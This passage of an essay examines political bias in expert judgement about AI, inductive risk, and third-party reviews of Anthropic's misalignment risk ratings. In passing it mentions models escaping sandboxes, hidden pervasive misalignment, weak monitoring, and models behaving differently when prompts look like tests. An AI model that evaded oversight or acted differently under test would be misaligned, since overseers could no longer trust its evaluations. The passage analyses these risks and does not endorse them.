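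A list of signatures shows that such a coalition is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common its members' views are, because organisers look for famous names from both sides. Bannon has campaigned for years against transhumanism, the T in TESCREAL, yet he also wants superintelligence banned. This suggests that fear of superintelligence doesn't have to come from the TESCREAL ideologies.

The third case is the strongest example of political labelling. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that its products might endanger national security. Trump denounced Anthropic as a radical-left company.

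Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

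Very little in this dispute is left-wing. Civil libertarians in both parties object to mass surveillance, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, condemned the designation. Anthropic also wants stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, a hawkish position. The company had not consistently sided with one party either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", but he responded to Sacks's attack in 2025 by praising Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI, Nolan reports. His most prominent defender that week was the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump. The argument was now about who had funded whom, and people's views on controlling AI hardly mattered to it.

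So Bristow and colleagues were right that opinions about AI don't divide neatly by party, and their warning has partly come true. Politicians cross party lines most readily over a particular law or danger, while officials and donors use the labels "left" and "right" when a company becomes an opponent. Money may also hold both parties back. Before the midterms, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to take on the AI industry, although most voters in each said they would stop building AI if they saw signs that it could destroy humanity.

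In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways researchers respond to the split between safety and ethics: confronting the other camp, ignoring it, working in parallel, and "critical bridging", in which people keep their disagreements but work together on problems that matter to both. Roytburg and Miller suggest some of these shared problems. For example, ethicists who want companies to explain automated decisions and safety researchers who study the inner workings of models both need to know why a system did what it did. Working on a shared problem won't settle which danger deserves more money, but it gives the two camps something they can check together.

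### Rights for machines

It is still mostly specialists who debate whether an AI could have moral status, but state legislators have begun to answer part of the question by deciding whether an AI can be a legal person. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or sue. Idaho ruled it out for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024 with a law sponsored by Walt Brooks, a Republican. In 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in Ohio, introduced House Bill 469, which would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

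Republican sponsorship fits the finding by Dreksler and colleagues that people further right are less willing to protect an AI with subjective experience. But the older laws cover more than AI. Idaho's also denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes bodies of water and plants. Environmental campaigners have sought legal rights for rivers and lakes, and conservatives in western states have resisted these efforts. Legislators seem to have added AI to a list that was already partisan because of this earlier dispute.

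The Ohio bill goes a step further, because it would declare AI systems "nonsentient". Refusing personhood is a policy that a legislature may have good reasons to adopt whatever machines feel, but whether they feel anything is a question of fact that a vote can't settle. If the bill passed and a future system did have experiences, the declaration would be false.

Opposition to machine rights also comes from outside the Republican Party. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, made a secular case in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that companies could soon build AI that seems conscious but isn't, and that many users would believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights. He said this would feed delusions, deepen social divisions and complicate existing struggles for human rights. He called research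 on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect, "both premature, and frankly dangerous".

The worry about human rights repeats the distraction argument, with imaginary suffering in place of imaginary catastrophe, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Suleyman has a stronger case when he asks companies not to design products that imitate feelings. His objection to the research is weaker, because careful studies are one of the few things that could correct any false beliefs people form about machine minds, and researchers who look for signs of experience may well report that they found none.

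Pope Leo XIV reached a similar policy from religious premises. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight, which is close to what Anthropic had asked of the Pentagon.

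Gebru and colleagues had made much the same point about responsibility in their reply to the pause letter: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." A Republican legislator, a Microsoft executive, the Pope and some of the industry's left-leaning critics therefore agree that people shouldn't treat machines as responsible persons, though they would disagree about almost everything else. The agreement is narrower than it looks, since one can hold a company liable for everything its AI does and still think it wrong to make the AI suffer, which is roughly how the law already treats animals.

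This coalition may not last. Most people are now sceptical about machine sentience, but in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), the psychologist Lucius Caviola, who worked on the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, expects that this could change as AI companions become more humanlike and people grow attached to them. He thinks the public might then disagree with experts, because a system's behaviour can be a poor guide to what happens inside it. Since nobody knows how to settle whether an AI is sentient, he thinks society could face a period of confusion and even conflict over AI rights.

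Caviola predicts a conflict but doesn't say it would be between left and right. It might divide people who live with AI companions from people who don't, or religious believers from secular people, and both parties include people on each side of those divides. But some Republican legislators have taken a position before most voters have thought about the question.

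## Have politics been shown to bias expert judgement in other fields?

Surveys show at most that AI experts' views are associated with their politics, and nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether politics changes how they handle evidence. Researchers have run such experiments on psychologists, economists and judges. Some reviewers and economists judged the same material differently depending on its conclusion or source, while judges deciding points of law showed no sign of political bias.

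Most of the methods for studying political bias in experts come from experiments on the public, and the main objection to those experiments also applies to several of the studies of experts.

### One piece of evidence, two readings

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, studies what he calls cultural cognition, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to the values of one's group. He places people on two worldview scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and one from individualist to communitarian (favouring collective responsibility). He then asks people with opposite worldviews to judge the same thing.

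*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which participants watched a video of a protest. Some read that the demonstrators opposed abortion, and others that they were protesting against discrimination over sexual orientation. People with opposing worldviews disagreed about the facts of what they had seen. In another experiment, by Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, people were more willing to accept a well-qualified scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusion suited their worldview. This helps to explain why both sides in a dispute about risk can sincerely believe that most scientists agree with them.

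Kahan claims that being good with numbers makes political bias worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave members of the public a table of results that was easy to misread. Suppose that 200 patients who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while among patients who didn't use it, 50 got better and 10 got worse. A hasty reader sees that 200 is the biggest number and concludes that the cream works. But only 67% of users improved, compared with 83% of non-users.

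The most numerate participants did much better than the rest when the table described a treatment for skin rashes. When the same numbers described a gun-control ban, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was wider among the more numerate.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the finding that numerate people read political data with more bias, which would be bad news for experts, since most of them are good with numbers. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people did read political data in a biased way, but did not find that numerate people were more biased. A guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own research group, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article, lists four studies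 from 2020 to 2022 that did not find the effect, and a fifth from 2023 that tried to address criticisms of the earlier ones and did not find it either. One of the four was *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance.

So skill with numbers probably doesn't reliably make political bias worse. But these failures don't show that it protects anyone from bias, and experts can't assume that it does.

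### Bias, or an honest prior belief?

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study reasoning and belief, have raised an objection that would apply even if all these results had replicated. People on the left and right differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe, so an experiment that sorts people by politics can't show which of the two made them doubt the evidence.

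Doubting an unwelcome study can be reasonable. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a gun ban reduces crime. She thinks half of all studies are sound, and that sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones are right only half the time. If a study finds that the ban reduced crime, then by Bayes' rule she should think it 60% likely to be sound. If a study with identical methods finds the opposite, she should think it 34% likely to be sound. She can therefore rate the same methods very differently without wanting either result to be true. A reader who started out 80% sure that bans don't work would reach the opposite ratings, and an experimenter could easily mistake both readers' reasoning for political bias.

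Scientists, too, seem to rate evidence more highly when it agrees with what they already believe. Kahan and his co-authors cite a 1993 paper by Jonathan Koehler on this "agreement effect".

Even if the objection is right, politics may have shaped the prior belief, as it could for experts who start with different estimates of AI risk. Enough good evidence will eventually persuade someone with an honest prior belief, whereas someone protecting a conclusion will keep finding new faults in the evidence. Experimenters can try to separate the two explanations by measuring beliefs beforehand and comparing people who shared them, or by varying a political detail that has no bearing on the right answer, but few studies of experts have done either.

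### Scientists who assess risks

The studies closest in subject to AI risk have some of the weakest designs. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially those of nuclear waste. Life scientists saw the risks of nuclear energy and waste, and environmental risks overall, as greater than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

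That could be a difference in values, if people who worry about nature are more likely to become biologists. It could equally be a difference in knowledge, since biologists know more about how radiation affects cells and engineers know more about how to contain it. Barke and Jenkins-Smith were among several researchers of the time who linked scientists' perceptions of technological risk to their political and social values, but a survey like theirs can't show whether the values or the perceptions came first.

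Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, suggested that for some elite groups, worry about new technologies was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society. Accelerationists say much the same about worry over AI today. But people who distrust large companies may also be quicker to notice real faults in their power stations, so a link between ideology and worry doesn't show that the worry is a surrogate.

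Expert judgement may depend on employers as well as values. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, found with colleagues that toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. This is evidence about employers rather than ideology, and toxicologists, like AI researchers, may choose employers that suit their views. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that worldviews and values influence scientists as well as the public, "particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise". He also points out that the definition of risk can determine which option looks best. Two analysts who agree on every fact may favour different technologies if one considers only expected deaths and the other also considers whether people consented to the danger.

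### Reviewers and economists

Experiments on peer review come closer to showing bias, because the experimenter randomly assigns which conclusion each reviewer sees. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two such experiments. In one, a classic study by Abramowitz and others, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Everyone read the same text except for the conclusion, in which the activists had either higher or lower wellbeing than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher wellbeing.

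Finseraas and others asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between a majority and minorities. Those who read a version with left-liberal implications thought the research design was better than the other researchers did, although the design was the same in every version.

This is close to the test that would show political bias in AI experts, and in both cases the result was what a critic of left-leaning universities would expect. But the reviewers might honestly have found one conclusion more plausible, perhaps because earlier research supported it. Whatever the reviewers' motives, a journal whose reviewers behave this way will publish more studies with one kind of conclusion.

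In a much larger experiment, reported in *Who said or what said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with a series of statements, and randomly varied the named source. Agreement fell significantly when the source was a less mainstream or non-mainstream economist instead of a mainstream one. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content, according to the summary reposted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

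Javdani and Chang tried to rule out the possibility that economists were reasonably trusting claims more when they came from someone with a good record. If so, changing or removing the name should have altered how confident economists were in their own evaluations, and it should have mattered more to those judging claims outside their specialism. Neither happened. The effect of changing or removing the name also differed substantially between economists of different political orientations.

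This makes simple, unbiased use of the name less likely, but I would not say it settles the matter.

Economists who saw different names on the same statement may not have been judging the same claim, because a complaint about the power of the rich implies a different programme when it comes from Karl Marx than when it comes from a central banker. The experiment also can't fully separate political bias from deference to authority, since mainstream economists are usually more eminent.

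### One dataset and 71 teams

Politics could also influence research before anyone reviews it, when researchers decide how to analyse their data. Borjas and Breznau looked for this in an earlier experiment, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

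On average, pro-immigration teams found that immigration slightly increased public support for social programs (an effect of 0.014), and anti-immigration teams found that it slightly reduced it (−0.019). That gap of 0.033 is small, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, disciplines, statistical skills and experience. A difference that big would move an estimate from the 16th percentile of the adjusted results to the 63rd.

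Five choices about the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap. For example, teams could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year, and they could analyse attitudes to health, jobs and other programmes separately or combine them into one score. Each option is defensible. A team's politics can matter even if nobody cheats, because people tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop when it seems right.

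Breznau and other colleagues had previously concluded from the same experiment that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. That analysis held the teams' choices constant, which would exclude any effect politics had on the results by influencing those choices.

Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and nobody can assign political views at random. The organisers would also see each researcher's answer about immigration laws, which may have discouraged some from admitting that they wanted tougher ones.

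Later criticism has been more serious. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but say that the result depends on a coding error. The adjustment for disciplines compares each team with others of a similar background, so a team alone in its category has no comparison and drops out. They report that this removed four teams, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When they put them back, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

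*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Stats and Society blog post about the critique, adds that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline. Adjustments more often shrink an association than create one, so this pattern needs a justification, and the critics say the original paper doesn't give one. A reader commented that it isn't clear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want, since some libertarians like immigration partly because it might weaken support for the welfare state.

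In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had tried 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions and found an effect in three, all close to the original. With so few anti-immigration teams and a result this sensitive to the method, the study is weak evidence that politics biased anyone. It is much better evidence that competent people can get very different answers from the same data, which gives bias plenty of opportunity to affect results.

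### What judges resisted

The best evidence that expertise can protect people from political bias comes from law. Kahan and Hoffman's team asked 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on two imaginary cases in which a law was ambiguous.

In the first case, the law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that aid workers had left the water for people entering the country illegally, and the other half read that construction workers had left it to drink while building a border fence. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre. Depending on the version, the centre either gave out free information on birth control and abortion services or counselled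 women on alternatives to abortion. The question was whether the officer was guilty if he hadn't known that the law forbade the leak.

Neither detail affects what the law means, so this design largely avoids the objection about prior beliefs. A person's views on immigration are not evidence about whether a water container is debris. Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists thought the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% thought the fence builders had. Egalitarian communitarians showed the opposite pattern, at 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the fence builders.

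The table shows how much likelier people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their worldview, averaged over both cases.

| Group | Effect of worldview, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges were clearly less biased than the public, and most of them reached the same ruling in both versions of each case. A small bias is still possible. The results were 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points, but less than three times as likely as if they had a bias of 5 points. The cases were also imaginary, with no career or election at stake.

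On questions outside the law, however, the judges were divided by worldview, much as the public was, over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training teaches people to notice what matters in a legal problem and ignore the rest, but that this skill doesn't carry over to other questions.

They suggest that climate scientists and other risk experts probably have similar protection within their own fields, citing surveys in which scientists were less divided over climate change than the public. This is a reasonable guess, but they admit that a direct study of scientists would be stronger evidence. The peer-review experiments, which tested how researchers judge research, are evidence against it.

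### Where values belong in the answer

Even judges divide along political lines when a legal question calls for a moral judgement. Kahan and his co-authors describe a study by Redding and Reppucci in which judges' political values predicted whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they would admit evidence about its power to deter crime.

Bioethicists advise on the ethics of medicine and research. A survey of 824 of them in the United States covered subjects such as abortion, medical aid in dying and the allocation of scarce resources. Their general principles about right and wrong predicted their views. Largent and Persad, who worked on the survey, report in the podcast episode *Is Bioethics OK?* that 87% of respondents called themselves politically liberal. Bioethicists were more likely than the public to think abortion permissible and less likely to approve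 of compensating organ donors.

A bioethicist's principles should predict their conclusions, so none of this shows bias. Bias would be a better explanation if, say, opponents of paying donors also dismissed sound evidence that payment increased the supply of kidneys. The survey does show that a field can give moral advice to a public that doesn't share its principles. Philosophy, where most people also lean left, has the same problem.

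### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

These studies suggest that bias is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous, when experts can defend many analyses, and when they find out late or never that they were wrong. One side's politics must also favour a particular answer. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. None of the experts in these studies was judging AI, so applying the conditions to AI is an inference by analogy.

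Some questions about AI risk leave little room for political bias. An engineer testing whether a model can escape a sealed environment is like a judge reading a statute, since both are answering questions within their training. A machine-learning researcher estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100 is more like a judge asked about climate change, because the estimate depends on how governments, companies and armies will behave, which training in machine learning doesn't cover. The evidence is also ambiguous, and feedback will come too late to improve the estimate.

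But left-right politics doesn't clearly favour either answer about extinction. If bias affects these forecasts, it may follow loyalty to the ethics or safety camp, or to an employer, and a survey that measured only left and right would miss it. Ordinary political bias is more likely in judgements about jobs and inequality. Employment figures are published every month, but economists can analyse them in as many ways as they can the immigration data, and each party already has a preferred view of who gains from new technology.

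Most political disagreement in machine ethics, as among bioethicists, is about values, so it isn't evidence of bias. But bias could affect the related factual questions, such as whether a hiring algorithm discriminates. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 25 in the second are qualified. An algorithm that picks exactly the qualified people passes one common test of fairness, because it treats equally qualified applicants equally, but fails another, because it selects twice as many people from the first group. An analyst who chooses the test after seeing the results has the same freedom as the immigration teams, and liberals and conservatives want different answers on this subject.

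Artificial consciousness meets the first three conditions most fully. Specialists have no agreed test for subjective experience, and theories differ on what counts as evidence of it, so the same system could pass under one theory and fail under another. An expert who misjudges a system may never find out. Specialists also do not converge on an answer as the judges did. They have so far lacked a strong political reason to prefer one answer, but that could change as legislators take positions on legal personhood for AI.

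The water-container experiment would adapt well to this question. Researchers could give consciousness specialists the same description of an AI system's structure and behaviour, and vary only whether a progressive charity or a conservative church had commissioned the system. The commissioner has no bearing on whether the system feels anything. If changing the commissioner shifted the verdicts of left-wing and right-wing specialists in opposite directions, their prior beliefs about machines could not explain the difference.

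## Should experts keep their values out of assessments of AI?

A consciousness specialist might give the same verdict on a system whoever had commissioned it, but would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a machine conscious. That depends partly on whether it would be worse to call a machine conscious when it isn't or to deny that it's conscious when it is. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such decisions to other people.

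According to the value-free ideal, experts can and should keep their values out of their assessments. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that the ideal allows non-scientific values to influence the choice of topic, but not any judgement about whether evidence supports a claim. Under this ideal, a researcher may study biased hiring software out of concern for justice, but may not accept a weak study of that software for the same reason. Philosophers are divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 44.0% thought that ideal scientific reasoning is necessarily value-laden, 17.7% that it is necessarily value-free, and 31.1% that it can be either.

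### How sure is sure enough?

The classic argument against the ideal comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Other critics had pointed out that scientists choose their topics and have human prejudices. Rudner thought those points too weak, because a defender of the ideal can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that prejudice is a lapse from good science. His own argument concerns the scientific method itself:

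1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make value judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens.

Rudner argues that we should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but that we need much less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

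The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk. The argument allows values to determine how much evidence is needed to accept a hypothesis, but not to count as evidence for it. A chemist who owns shares in the drug company, for example, has no more reason than anyone else to think the drug is safe.

### Same risk, different policy

A simple calculation shows how much the height of the bar can matter. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of L units if some danger turned out to be real. If the probability of the danger is p, the measure saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

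p × L > 1, or p > 1/L

Suppose two experts agree that p, the probability of the loss, is 1%. One thinks the loss would be 50 times as bad as the cost of the measure to prevent it. On that view the measure is worthwhile only if p is above 2%, so this expert opposes it. The other thinks the loss would be 1,000 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%, and so supports the measure. The first might tell a journalist that the risk is negligible, and the second that it is serious. They would seem to disagree about the danger, although both are comparing the same 1% with different thresholds.

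L is partly a matter of fact, since it depends on how many people would be hurt. It also depends on whether people who might live in the distant future count, and on how one weighs lives against money or freedom. People can dispute the cost of the measure in the same way. Marc Andreessen thinks slowing AI down leads to deaths, so he would put the cost of a delay far above 1. At a cost of 20 units, even the expert with the higher L would need a probability above 2% to favor the measure.

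But people can disagree about policy without disagreeing about values. If the measure would work only one time in twenty, the threshold for L = 1,000 again rises to 2%. Two people with the same values and estimate of the danger could then disagree about the policy because one of them doubts that the measure works.

The formula also contains a value judgement, because it treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10. Many people would accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid a 1% chance of ruin. Others distrust any rule under which a large enough loss justifies acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, because such a rule could justify acting on almost any frightening story.

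### Could experts just report the odds?

The example suggests a division of labour, in which experts supply p and the public or its representatives supply L. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, defended a similar division in 1956. He denied that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job, because people use the same hypothesis for many decisions with different stakes. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. The doctor and the vet can both use a probability that the batch is safe, but no single verdict of "safe" suits both decisions.

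Rudner answered this objection three years before Jeffrey made it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. The logic is doubtful, because people can be fairly sure that it will rain without reaching a further conclusion about how sure they are.

The argument works better as a description of how expert panels produce numbers. To publish an estimate of 1%, a panel has to choose a model, decide which past cases are comparable, throw out some data and at some point stop checking. A mistake at any of these steps could hurt people who relied on the number.

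Isaac Levi, another philosopher, replied to Rudner by separating belief from action. Someone who only wants the truth can decide what to believe by the standards of inquiry, and leave ethics to whoever acts on the belief. That is a good answer for a theory of the early universe, but it is less helpful for AI risk, where people usually ask for an estimate because they have to decide something.

In 2000, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas showed that difficult choices can come early in research. In studies she described, rats ate dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a risk. Counting them as cancer protects the public at some expense to industry, and counting them as healthy does the reverse.

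AI research has borderline cases too. Yann LeCun blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly built sandboxes, but someone else could record it as a loss of control. An estimate of how often models escape control will depend on who classifies the incidents, even if that person never states an opinion about policy.

Douglas concluded that values are unavoidable in science but should play a limited role. Values play a direct role when they serve as a reason for a claim, as when someone accepts a study because it would help the case for regulation. They play an indirect role when they only help decide how much evidence is enough. In her view, values may play a direct role when scientists choose a topic or rule out a cruel experiment, but only an indirect role once scientists have the evidence.

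Most people would roughly agree on where values may enter an assessment, but the limit is hard to enforce. An expert who dislikes regulation can keep asking for one more study, and each request will sound like ordinary scientific caution. It helps if experts say beforehand what evidence would satisfy them, because raising the standard after seeing the results is a bad sign.

Douglas's view also leaves open whose values should set the thresholds. If experts use their own, the thresholds will reflect the values of a group that is further left and much less religious than the public.

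Gregor Betz, a philosopher who works on climate policy, defended the value-free ideal in 2013. He argues that citizens' values should guide policy in a democracy, so experts shouldn't bring in their own. He thinks experts can avoid doing so by hedging. Instead of accepting or rejecting a risky hypothesis, they can say that an outcome is possible, or that its probability lies within a certain range. If they hedge enough, their claim will be so well supported that nobody needs to worry about the consequences of its being wrong.

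Hedging does keep values out, but it makes an assessment less useful for making decisions. Suppose a panel reports that the probability of some disaster is between 0.1% and 10%. By the formula above, anyone whose L is over 1,000 should take the measure and anyone whose L is under 10 should not. The report doesn't settle the matter for people whose L is in between, and they may be most of the people who asked.

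Someone also has to choose how wide the range should be, since a range meant to contain the truth 99% of the time will be wider than one meant to contain it 90% of the time. A range for the risk of human extinction that was wide enough to satisfy every expert would give readers almost no information.

### Evidence without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official attempt at Betz's ideal in AI. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and an advisory panel includes people nominated by about thirty countries. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

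The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them, and identifies where experts disagree. It makes no policy recommendations. Bengio's personal view that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable does not belong in such a document.

The International AI Safety Report calls the main difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on limited evidence may impose useless measures, and officials who wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. This is Rudner's problem, but here it falls to people with the authority to settle it. Unlike a machine-learning professor, a minister has to answer for a bad guess about L and may lose the next election over it.

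Still, leaving out recommendations doesn't remove every value judgement. The writers have to decide when to call evidence "limited" and when to call it "growing", and lobbyists on both sides will quote that wording. Somebody also had to choose the report's scope. It covers general-purpose AI, so it leaves out a simple scoring formula that wrongly stops people's welfare payments, however many people the formula harms.

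### "Low" by whose standard?

An AI company has to decide whether to keep using its models, so it can't only summarise the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with unintended goals) as low. The previous rating was "very low", which the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support. When the same evidence fits two ratings, choosing between them partly means deciding which mistake would be worse.

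Anthropic built its case from claims that express likelihood in words. It judged "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a serious hidden fault that affects everything a model does, to be "very unlikely". It supported this judgement with four narrower claims. In two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on an assessment of the current ones, it rated such a fault "unlikely". In the other two, which concern how it trains its models, it rated the fault only "somewhat unlikely".

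Whether four modest claims add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence alone would move a person from even odds to one of those figures. Together, the four would reduce the probability to about 0.6% if they were fully independent, but to no lower than 15% if they all rested on the same observations. A reviewer has to judge where the probability falls between those figures, and one who dreads missing a catastrophe will want stronger evidence of independence.

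The reviewers in this case came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was indeed probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

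The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports both verdicts in a single heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. The verdicts are compatible because they depend on different standards of proof. A court can likewise find someone liable for damages on the balance of probabilities after a jury has acquitted that person of the crime. A best guess is enough for a reader who thinks a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as a pause, but a reader who thinks it would be a million times as bad needs something much closer to proof, which METR didn't find.

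Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, which would make a rating of "low" weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is higher than the company believes. If the company's methods would miss a higher risk four times out of five, a rating of "low" lowers that chance only to about 8%. If they would miss it one time in ten, the same rating lowers it to about 1%.

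The review was fairly light. METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders had only that public evidence when judging the rating.

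METR had applied a similar distinction to the company's previous report, the February 2026 edition. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found inadequate support for the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development, since the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The reviewers could reject the argument without saying that its conclusion was false.

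METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Plausibility may be enough for an early warning. People install smoke alarms that go off when someone burns toast because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, and a company that waited for proof before admitting it had crossed an early-warning threshold would defeat the threshold's purpose.

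The values at stake in this dispute concern caution and who is harmed by each kind of mistake, rather than left-right politics. An unnecessary pause would hurt the company most, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Even an honest company could therefore set a lower safety standard than the public would.

### Who chooses the dangers?

METR and Anthropic at least agreed on which danger to assess. But in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science policy office, argue that no small group of experts, least of all technologists on their own, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe AI should follow.

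Lazar and Nelson call for a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions that build and use it. A laboratory test can show whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but not that the company rushed to release it ahead of a rival or that landlords are using it to turn away tenants.

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept much of this, since the ideal allows values in the choice of topic. This defence works for a single study but is weaker for a summary of a whole field, which will contain no findings on dangers that nobody chose to study. Busy officials would probably act only on the well-studied dangers, so the choice of topics would also shape policy.

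Lazar and Nelson make a better case for who should have a say than for the claim that the present priorities are wrong. Any other list of dangers, including theirs, would also reflect somebody's values. Specialists also sometimes have to identify a possible danger before others can discuss it. For example, hardly anyone outside the field could have asked for research into whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, because so few people knew that this might happen.

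### How likely must a mind be?

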